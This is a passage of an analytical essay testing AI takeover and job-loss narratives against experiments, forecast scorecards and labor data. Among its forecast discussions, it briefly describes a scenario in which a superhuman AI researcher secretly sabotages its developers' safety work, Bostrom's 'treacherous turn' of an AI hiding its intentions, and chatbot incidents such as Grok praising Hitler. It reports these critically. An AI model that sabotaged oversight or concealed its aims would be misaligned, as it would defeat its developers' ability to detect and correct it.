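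Krugman's *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* compares the memo to Orson Welles's 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which presented a Martian invasion as a series of news reports. Krugman writes that thousands of Americans panicked, partly because the Depression and the approach of war had already frightened them. He thinks the memo "may have played a role" on Monday, although it contained no new facts, because investors were similarly nervous about tariffs and a possible attack on Iran. Van Geelen mostly agrees. He told Bloomberg that the reaction surprised him and that the memo had set off worries investors already had, according to Oninvest's *Alchemist who earned 200*.

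Krugman doesn't mention that historians such as Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow have argued that few people panicked in 1938 and that newspapers greatly exaggerated the story. This makes his comparison more apt, because reporters who have to explain a 1 percent market fall by the evening also have a reason to blame a piece of fiction, which makes a very good headline.

The memo probably hurt a few companies. American Express is the best example, because card fees were a direct target of the memo and no other news about the company seems to explain such a large fall. But financial companies as a group were down 3.4 percent during the day, so the memo may explain only about half of American Express's drop. Its effect on the whole market was an unknown fraction of 1 percent, and technology shares rose again on Tuesday.

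A story can also move prices without convincing anyone. An investor who thinks the memo is nonsense may still sell American Express on Monday morning, expecting other readers to sell. Van Lente described a similar process, in which people who doubt a promise still find it too risky to ignore.

### Testing the distraction claim on readers

Critics of takeover stories worry that these stories distract from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in which *Nature*'s editors told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI was already causing harm.

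Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, each of whom took part in only one. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't choose them afterwards to fit the results.

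The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about benefits. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of The New York Times, so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm and, in the later studies, how likely the harm was within ten years and how serious it would be.

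The headlines about existential threats raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first study they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. Participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

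In the second study, however, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed the usual standard for significance after a correction for the large number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question in the larger third study and found a rise of 0.11, which could easily be due to chance. Their figures imply that the true effect in that study was probably between a fall of about 0.2 and a rise of about 0.4. So a large distraction effect is unlikely, but a very small one is still possible.

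The ratings may also fail to measure what critics mean by distraction. Someone can rate every danger nine out of ten, but attention and money are limited. Suppose a foundation has $10 million a year for work on AI, and its directors read a takeover story and become more worried about extinction but no less worried about biased hiring software. They might still move $3 million from work on hiring software to work on extinction, even though the experiment would count them as not distracted.

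Legislators are in a similar position, since a committee can hold only so many hearings. They also hear from lobbyists and experts for years, whereas the participants read five headlines and answered questions immediately. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews how people talk about AI as if it were human. It accepts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

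Anyone who claims that extinction talk distracts institutions still has to show that the talk caused the distraction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds a gap in the first step of the critics' argument, which is that extinction talk increased hype and investment. ChatGPT could have increased both the investment and the talk.

### An evening at Harvard

Headlines expose readers to only a little of a story. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares presented *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at a public event at Harvard. He spoke for 13 minutes, discussed the argument for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a physics teacher who raised objections, and took questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026).

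About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similar rose from 50 percent to 70 percent over the evening. The size of that rise is mostly a result of how the survey recorded the answers. People chose from ranges such as 40–60 percent and 60–80 percent, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer.

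Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and 2 lowered them. A defender could say that newcomers had finally heard a good argument, and a critic could say that they were the easiest to frighten, and the survey is consistent with both explanations.

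The study's design is also much weaker than Hoes and Gilardi's. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and its starting estimate of 50 percent was ten times the median among AI researchers in 2023. Respondents had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised their estimates. The study had no comparison group that heard a different speaker, such as Pinker. One of the two researchers was the speaker, and people may also have felt some pressure to agree with him, even anonymously. The researchers did not ask them again a month later. Kestin and Soares acknowledge several of these limits.

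The survey gives some evidence that a takeover story can persuade interested people for an hour. It included no questions about present harms, so it can't show whether the story distracts people from them.

### What lawmakers have covered

In politics, the distraction claim is that legislators neglect real harms in favor of speculative ones. A British House of Lords committee warned that apocalyptic concerns "must not distract policymakers" from nearer problems, as *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports. The committee also accepted that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out.

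People were discussing human extinction from AI in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament before the British government held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, according to *Big bang, low bar*. But laws are a better guide than summits to what politicians have been willing to do, because summits don't bind anybody.

| Law | What it mainly covers | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
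| EU AI Act (2024) | Bans on uses such as social scoring; rules for AI in hiring, lending and policing; safety duties for the most powerful models | Mostly present, some catastrophic |
| Colorado AI Act (2024) | Discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans and housing | Present |
| US Take It Down Act (2025) | Sexual images published without consent, including AI fakes | Present |
| California SB 243 (2025) | Companion chatbots, including protections against suicide | Present |
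| California SB 53 (2025) | Safety plans and incident reports for the most powerful models | Catastrophic |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Similar to SB 53 | Catastrophic |

These are only some of the best-known laws, but they don't suggest that speculative risks have crowded out other risks. Even the laws about catastrophe aren't mainly about extinction. Under SB 53, an incident is catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The law's examples include help with biological weapons and major cyberattacks.

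Governor Gavin Newsom of California has decided on bills about both AI catastrophe and present harms, so his record is a good place to look for distraction. In 2024 he signed more than a dozen AI bills, many of them about deepfakes and other present problems, but vetoed SB 1047, the main bill about catastrophe. In 2025 he signed both SB 53 and the chatbot law, but vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying only on software to fire people. A critic could cite the 2025 veto as evidence of distraction, and a defender could cite the 2024 veto as evidence against it, but neither shows that a bill failed because legislators were thinking about superintelligence.

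End-of-work stories have also drawn political attention. Chilson and Frazier complained in February that frightened voters were pressing legislators to restrict AI. Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI & Tech Brief* that by July more than 200 economists and prominent figures in AI were urging action on economic disruption, and that support for a moratorium on data centers was becoming mainstream among House Democrats. The optimistic version has political uses too. Axios reported in February that Kevin Warsh, Trump's nominee to lead the Federal Reserve, was arguing that AI would raise productivity enough for the Fed to cut interest rates without causing inflation.

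Counting laws doesn't show how well anyone enforces them, and the rules about present harms have had trouble even taking effect. Colorado delayed its discrimination law before it took effect. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of the rules on hiring, lending and policing by up to 16 months, although its rules for general-purpose models already applied. This is the best evidence for the critics, since regulators were going ahead with the part of the law that covers catastrophes while proposing to delay much of the rest. But the Commission's reasons were that technical standards were late and companies needed relief from compliance costs, so extinction talk is a poor explanation for the delay.

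## How forecasts of AI's abilities have fared, and how the critics' have

Critics who compare AI forecasters to prophets imply that most of the forecasters' dated predictions will fail, and that the forecasters will then move the dates without learning anything. Both claims can be checked against the many predictions of human-level AI made since the 1950s.

### Decades of missed dates

The early forecasts did badly. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably exist before 2000, and Vinge's thirty-year deadline passed in 2023. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined a database of 257 predictions about AI. They worked at Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's institutes, so the study came from within the movement. Of the 257 predictions, 95 gave a date for a machine about as capable as a person. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint when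 the forecaster had given a range.

The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between forecasters were common. Forecasters most often predicted that AI was 15 to 25 years away. Fifteen of the predictions had failed by 2012, and those had most often given the same range. A cynical explanation is that predicting AI in twenty years makes a researcher's work sound important, and nobody can prove the prediction wrong before the researcher retires.

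Armstrong and Sotala's most striking claim was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, but this came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the column they had read as "expert or not" actually recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction. Good, Kurzweil and Moravec each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake, and Armstrong regrouped the data. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54 percent of predictions put it 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27 percent among other AI researchers and 13 percent among people who were neither researchers nor futurists. Those trying to build AGI were therefore the most optimistic, but this doesn't show who was right, since a 2005 prediction of AGI within 25 years, for example, doesn't come due until 2030.

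The database also makes the field seem to have expected AI sooner than it did. MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, points out that people who think AI is close are more likely to make a public prediction about it.

Armstrong and Sotala found little sign that people expect AI to arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. This pattern, which an editor of *Wired* named the "Maes–Garreau law" in 2007, would have been excellent evidence for the religious and psychological readings. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. About nine would have done so by chance if the predictions had been scattered evenly over the thirty years before and after that date. Even Kurzweil doesn't fit the law well, since he would be 97 in 2045 and is relying on his pills to keep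 him alive until then.

### What happens when prophecy fails

Critics who expect believers to dismiss a missed date often cite *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, announced that a flood would devastate North America on December 21 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. The psychologists and their paid observers joined the group by pretending to believe. When no saucers came, Martin said she had received a message that her group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. According to the book, people who had avoided publicity now looked for converts, because winning others over eased the discomfort of having been wrong, which Festinger called cognitive dissonance. The case became one of the most famous in social psychology.

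Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, used a newly unsealed box of Festinger's papers to argue that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it. The group had been recruiting for months. One of Martin's followers had sent her prophecy to more than fifty editors and publishers, and Martin said that aliens had told her to spread the news. Riecken had let the group treat him as a spiritual authority called Brother Henry. On the night of the failure, he criticized Martin's first explanation and walked out. She wrote the message about the light only after he had come back and declared that his doubts were gone. The group soon broke up. Her later followers published two dozen volumes of teachings, with no defense of the prophecy in any of them. Kelly also lists studies of other religious groups in which a failed prophecy reduced conviction or recruitment.

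Kelly goes a little far in saying that Martin recanted. Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and her follower Charles Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted. That sounds more like explaining a mistake away than admitting one. The historian Aaron Gulyas notes in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* that their belief in UFOs deepened afterwards. A reader in the online discussion *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* added that, if Kelly is right, the psychologists are a better example of their theory than the cult, because their own prediction failed and they then persuaded others to believe it.

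The book is therefore poor support for the claim that a missed date makes believers more fervent. It still may be true that people quietly drop a date and keep the broader belief. AI forecasters could certainly do this. To tell whether they are learning, we have to check whether they revise their forecasts when the evidence changes, including by moving a date closer, which a prophet whose date has passed cannot do.

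### Two measures of what AI can do

The best-known measure of ability for scoring recent forecasts is METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by the hours a skilled human needs, that an AI completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the original trend for 2019 to 2025 as a doubling about every seven months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and at that rate it would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. Instead, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

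The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data while allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Earlier in 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Tenfold increases in the horizon also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, so getting from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

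Mathematics is a clearer test, because a proof is either right or wrong. In their 2012 paper, Armstrong and Sotala distinguished "grind", progress that comes from a lot of work and money, from insight, which nobody can schedule. One of their examples of a problem needing insight was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. It was proved in November 2026 with the help of AI. Their other example, P versus NP, a question in computer science, is still open. Alexander adds that an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases. Critics who said that machines could grind but never have an original idea were wrong.

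But these successes came in work that a computer can check, such as code and formal proofs, so companies can train AI on millions of attempts and reward the correct ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that the acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, probably for this reason. METR also tried tasks that require judgment. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

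### Scoring *AI 2027*

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 from the scenario *AI 2027*. It scored each quantitative prediction by comparing the actual pace of progress with the pace in the scenario, so 100 percent means on schedule and 50 percent means half speed. The overall score was about 65 percent.

| Claim in *AI 2027* | Prediction | Outcome |
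|---|---|---|
| Best score at fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified), mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly rate of revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| AI personal assistants, mid-2025 | Available but not widely used | Much as predicted |

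These writers graded their own predictions, which warrants some suspicion, but they chose the lower of two averages. Counting every prediction separately would have given them 75 percent. They were more generous to themselves about time horizons. They report that progress was at 104 percent of the pace in their underlying model but 66 percent of the pace on the graph they published, which contained an error. The published graph is the fairer standard. Some of their qualitative predictions were also too easy, and they admit that one passage described things that were already true when they wrote it.

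Their predictions for 2026 have been more accurate so far. In the story, the leading company reaches $55 billion in yearly revenue and a value of $2.5 trillion. One of the forecasters reported in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts that real revenue was ahead of the story and valuations were about on track.

Other forecasters made similar errors. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey whose respondents expected a score of 88 percent on the software test by the end of 2025. The actual score was 81 percent. They also expected AI companies' revenue to be only about half of what it was. If they had just been repeating the companies' sales talk, they would probably have overestimated revenue too.

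In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon of any AI model at the end of the year. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and she decided that her forecast had been much too cautious (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). If METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is comparable, her original forecast was very good and she was wrong to revise it. The comparison is rough, though, because the November tasks were harder.

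Longer forecasts are harder to score. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Kokotajlo described the next five years in an essay called "What 2026 Looks Like". In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander calls the essay a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years up to 2025, though he was working with Kokotajlo by then. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness" in 2024. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* marks one of his claims as plainly wrong, that secret methods would give American companies a lasting lead over China. His largest claims, including AGI by 2027, were still open.

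### Moving the date in both directions

During 2025, forecasters at the AI Futures Project moved their dates later. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AI that could do all of a company's coding was 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s. On November 10, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the dates earlier. It forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term roughly means AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it.

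They changed their minds mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have been surprising. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The story in *AI 2027* reaches that point five months later. Real events were moving at two-thirds of the scenario's pace in early 2026, but they may now be ahead of it on how much AI speeds up AI research, the development that drives its plot.

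Their own model had given this less than a 4 percent chance only three months earlier. They said so openly and listed possible reasons the model was wrong, which someone who moved a date only to protect a belief would not do. But forecasts that go from 2027 to the 2030s and back in nineteen months are too imprecise to plan one's life around. The latest change also depends on evidence that outsiders can't examine, because Anthropic removed from the published report most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping its competitors.

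In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) reached a much less dramatic conclusion by comparing forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about how AI performs in their own staff's work. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the *AI 2027* curve gives lengths more than 110 times either company's figure. Naam's extrapolation from METR's chart gives 26.7 hours for September 2026, while his ratios imply about 12 minutes for OpenAI and about 9 for Google.

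This very large gap supports critics who say forecasters leave out the messy parts of a job. Naam discusses several objections, including that some of the tasks may have been impossible for anyone and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. AI with short horizons could also still write most of a company's code, since a programmer can give it hundreds of small tasks and reject the failures, but it is less likely to replace the programmer next year. Naam still thinks the forecasters have in many cases been "stunningly accurate", and says they built their models before this kind of data existed.

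### Scoring the sceptics

Critics of AI have made famous predictions too. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five cases, two of them by the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle. Searle's claim is hard to score because no achievement by a machine could prove it wrong. He argued that a computer following rules would not understand anything, however well it behaved.

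Pinker has been more willing to predict what machines will do, and Alexander's open letter lists three occasions. In 2019, around the time of GPT-2, Pinker doubted, by Alexander's account, that AI would become much more intelligent than it already was. In 2022 the two men joined an online debate about whether larger language models would stop making silly mistakes. The psychologist Gary Marcus had found that models at the time gave wrong answers when asked how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then one more. Alexander predicted that larger models would get this right, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 came out within a year and could solve the problem. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI still couldn't infer that a person who was alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said, "I doubt it will improve exponentially."

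The 2022 guess was wrong. The 2023 one was wrong on METR's measure, since a time horizon that keeps doubling at regular intervals is growing exponentially. Naam's figures leave more doubt about everyday work. An opponent chose these three statements, so a fair score would need a list that neither man had picked.

In an open letter published ten days before Alexander's, Pinker had restated his more general claim that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others. This claim has held up better than his guesses about particular models. Systems that prove theorems have yet to design a test that METR's staff want to use. But the claim is also much harder to disprove, because it doesn't say which problems will stay difficult or for how long. Pinker agrees with Alexander that bets are useful and thinks they should be about "verifiable predictions", so by his own standard he ought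 to name some tasks and a year.

In November Pinker quoted the killing of humanity in *AI 2027* and remarked that the writers' most likely year was about six weeks away. 2027 was their most likely year for AGI, and the killing in the story takes place in mid-2030, but a reader could easily conclude from Pinker's passage that they expected everybody to die in 2027. They should still answer for their AGI forecast when 2027 is over.

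Most of the sociologists and scholars of religion made no forecasts, reasonably, since they were studying the storytellers. When they did comment on the technology, they tended to describe its current limits as if they would last. Geraci's 2018 remark about email software, for example, was true at the time but a poor guide to the next eight years. Sceptics have done much better when they doubted how quickly employers would adopt AI, as the outcome of Hinton's forecast about radiologists showed.

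### Claims that no record tests yet

These scores all concern what AI can do, how soon, and how much money it makes. On those questions, people who expected rapid progress have done better than people who expected it to stall, though they were often early. The takeover story also requires a superintelligence that has goals in conflict with ours and defeats us. Nothing that has happened so far shows whether Kokotajlo's 80 percent chance of extinction or Pinker's "preposterous" is closer to the truth, because both men expected humanity to be alive in December 2026.

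A good record of forecasting AI's abilities is only a limited reason to trust someone's forecasts about extinction. Armstrong and Sotala reviewed research on when experts' judgment is reliable, and two of the main conditions are that the task repeats and that experts quickly find out whether they were right. Forecasting the next benchmark score meets both conditions fairly well, since new models appear every few months. Forecasting what a superintelligence would want meets neither, so someone who is excellent at predicting benchmark scores can be no better than anyone else at predicting that.

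The takeover story makes some claims about how AI will behave before the takeover. *AI 2027* predicted that by late 2025, unless users encouraged them, chatbots in ordinary use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when one told a user to die. Its writers name a possible counterexample, the "MechaHitler" episode of July 2025, in which Elon Musk's chatbot Grok praised Hitler, partly because of what users had typed. If this episode counts against the prediction, the prediction was too optimistic about how chatbots would behave.

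A much more important test comes later in the story, when the company's staff find signs that an AI better than any human researcher is sabotaging their safety work. If AI reaches that level and careful inspection finds no such signs, the takeover story should lose a lot of credibility, even before 2030. Defenders could answer that a clever enough AI would hide the signs, as Bostrom's "treacherous turn" predicts. That may be true, but it would also mean that no result could count against the belief, so defenders should say now what kind of inspection would reassure them.

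## What has happened to work so far

Governments measure hiring, pay and unemployment every month, so the story that AI will end work can already be checked against data, unlike the story that AI will take over. So far the American figures show no general collapse in employment, but young people in the occupations most exposed to AI are having trouble finding work. Economists disagree about how much of that trouble AI has caused.

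### The whole economy

Brookings describes a study with the Budget Lab at Yale that found a mostly stable labor market in the 33 months after ChatGPT came out. The study looked for a fall in the share of Americans who work in office jobs, which should happen if AI were destroying those jobs on a large scale. The Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) reports that the mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the change began before AI was in wide use. It found no visible relationship between an occupation's exposure to AI and its employment or unemployment. An update in 2026 reached much the same conclusion, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*.

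This method can miss large changes in employment. If employers stopped hiring 22-year-old accountants but kept all their other accountants, the share of workers who are accountants would hardly change for years. If AI removed a tenth of the jobs in every occupation, the mix of occupations wouldn't change at all.

In the summer of 2026, the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon had the pollster YouGov ask 1,250 American workers whether they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 3 percent said yes, while about 9 percent reported a promotion or other advancement that they connected with AI, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). The 3 percent amounts to fewer than 40 people, and workers don't always know why they lost a job. The survey also can't count jobs that employers decided not to advertise.

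### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best evidence that something is wrong comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, which runs the payrolls of firms employing over 26 million Americans. The main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. The paper ranks occupations by exposure score, divides them into five groups, and compares the groups at each age.

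Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in the whole sample rose by about 6 percent. Even the most exposed group of occupations grew by about 4 percent. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. So for every 100 young workers in exposed occupations in 2022, there were 89 in 2026, when there would have been 110 if they had kept pace. The shortfall is

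1 − 89/110 ≈ 0.19,

or 19 percent. It was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, and the declines are concentrated where people use AI to do a task for them instead of helping them do it.

These figures are compatible with Yale's because young workers make up less than a tenth of the sample, and a little over half of them were in the exposed groups in 2022. Young workers would notice the missing jobs, but these come to about 1 percent of all jobs in the sample, which would be easy to overlook in a national total.

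Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the shortfall, and they give several reasons for doubt. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and controlling for this shrinks the gap between the most and least exposed occupations from 18 percentage points to 9. They answer that AI may be reducing employment among graduates in particular, since it is best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. The most exposed occupations also boomed during the pandemic, and about 13 of the 30 points they have since lost relative to the least exposed only reversed those gains.

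The most worrying objection is that the gap for young workers is much smaller in a large government survey. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, where the data are also consistent with no gap. ADP's sample has too many large firms and exposed occupations to represent the whole country, so the gap may be real in the firms it covers and considerably smaller elsewhere.

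Rising interest rates are another possible cause, since the Federal Reserve began raising them a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) makes this case in its headline. But the occupations hurt most by rising rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. Adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the payroll result, and the gap kept widening after rates began to fall. The available measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it could understate how much high rates hurt office hiring.

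### Why hiring falls before unemployment rises

The payroll data show that firms hired fewer young workers in exposed occupations, while those already employed did not leave or lose their jobs more often than before. Employment can fall this way without dismissals. If 12 of a company's 100 employees leave every year and it replaces only eight, it will have 96 employees a year later.

The four people the company didn't hire may never appear in the unemployment figures. Some will stay in school or take a different job. Others will stop looking, and American statisticians generally count people as unemployed only if they have looked for work in the past four weeks. Even a graduate who keeps looking has no previous occupation, so they don't raise the measured unemployment rate for accountants or programmers.

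Critics say that forecasters confuse what AI can do with what happens in a workplace, and a study of the labor market that Anthropic published in March 2026 illustrates the difference. Its exposure score is stricter than most. A task counts only if a language model could in theory speed it up and people use Claude for it at work, and it counts for half as much if Claude only assists. By this measure, Claude covered 33 percent of the tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, although language models could in theory have sped up 94 percent. Doctors' offices could use AI to authorize prescription refills, for instance, but Anthropic had not seen anyone use Claude to do it.

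Anthropic then compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30 percent who had no exposure, using the government's monthly household survey. The difference between their unemployment rates had hardly changed since ChatGPT's release, and the study would probably have detected a change of about one percentage point. But people aged 22 to 25 were starting jobs in exposed occupations at a 14 percent lower rate than in 2022. This drop was only just statistically significant, and there was none among older workers.

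The AI company had a conflict of interest because it was studying the effects of its own product. Its exposure score also counts only what people do with Claude. It isn't clear which way the company's interest would bias the results, because finding large job losses would make Claude look powerful to employers, while finding small ones would reassure legislators.

Newer research is less reassuring about unemployment. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland in November, finds that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. People in those occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, though they are not losing their jobs faster. Kaymak had several more months of data than Anthropic, which may explain part of the disagreement.

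A standard formula shows how slower hiring can raise unemployment without any extra layoffs. If a share s of workers lose or leave their jobs each month, and a share f of unemployed people find one, the unemployment rate settles at

u = s / (s + f)

If 1 percent of employed people become unemployed each month and 25 percent of unemployed people find work, unemployment is about 3.8 percent and the average search lasts four months. If only the second rate falls, to 20 percent, unemployment rises to about 4.8 percent. That rate would have to fall to 9 percent, making the average search eleven months, for unemployment to reach 10 percent, the bottom of Amodei's range. A hiring slowdown can do a lot of harm long before it produces the crisis in the end-of-work story, and employers would probably have to start firing people too for that crisis to arrive within a few years.

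Slower hiring also affects people whose work has little to do with AI. In *Aggregate or Structural?*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) broke down by group of workers the decline in the rate at which Americans left unemployment between July 2023 and March 2026. An earlier article in their series, *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (2026), attributes almost all of the recent rise in unemployment to this decline. People with steady work histories in highly exposed occupations had the largest drop, but they account for at most a third of the overall decline. Workers with little exposure account for about half. The researchers conclude that AI is an important cause but explains less than half of the decline. Even that may be too confident, because they classified occupations using an exposure measure from 2020, before ChatGPT was released.

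Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined unemployment among the class of 2026. They compared graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August with those of the previous four summers, and also with older graduates and young people without a degree. The recent graduates' unemployment rate did not spike, and it did not rise significantly faster than that of either comparison group. This held when they included people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. The household survey reaches only a limited number of recent graduates each month, so it could have missed a modest rise. Smith (2026), in *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates*, published by the Dallas Fed that September, thinks AI has reduced demand for positions whose tasks it can do more efficiently than people.

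### Workplaces with and without AI

All these American studies compare exposed occupations with less exposed ones, which differ in many ways besides their exposure to AI. A more direct approach is to compare people who use AI with similar people who don't. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, did this in Denmark, where they could link survey answers from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of pay and hours. They chose 11 highly exposed occupations, including accounting, journalism, software development and teaching.

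Researchers compared how pay and hours changed for chatbot users and similar non-users after ChatGPT appeared. By December 2024 the difference between the groups was almost zero, and the researchers could rule out an average effect of more than 2 percent. Low use does not explain this result. Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained people to use them, 28 percent of workers used one every day and 19 percent said it saved them more than an hour a day. Most users said they spent the saved time on other parts of their job.

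The study also casts doubt on the usual reading of the American payroll data. Employment weakened among young Danes in exposed occupations too, but no more at workplaces that had encouraged chatbots than at workplaces that hadn't. If AI were replacing beginners, one would expect the workplaces that encouraged it to have cut back most.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that such comparisons have their own problems. Firms that adopt AI may already be growing faster, which would hide any cuts. A firm without AI may also hire fewer people because it expects to adopt AI soon or is losing customers to a rival that already uses it. In both cases AI would reduce hiring at both kinds of firm, and the comparison would show no effect. The Danish data also end in 2024, when most people were using chatbots to draft text, so they provide little evidence about agents that work for hours on their own.

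### Judging the predictions

Several heads of AI companies have predicted changes to work that should, at least in part, have happened by now. In March 2025, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months.

| Prediction | How it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90 percent of code in three to six months | Too early for programmers in general, though AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories |
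| Amodei, May 2025: half of entry-level office jobs gone and unemployment at 10–20 percent in one to five years | The one-year version failed, and the five-year version runs to May 2030 |
| Altman: more people displaced by now | Wrong, as he has said himself |
| Larry Fink of the investment company BlackRock, 2026: possibly the highest graduate unemployment in years | No spike in the summer of 2026 |

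According to Anthropic's study, American unemployment would rise from 4 to 13 percent if every worker in the most exposed tenth of the workforce lost their job. Amodei's prediction about unemployment would require job losses on roughly this scale, and nothing close to that has happened.

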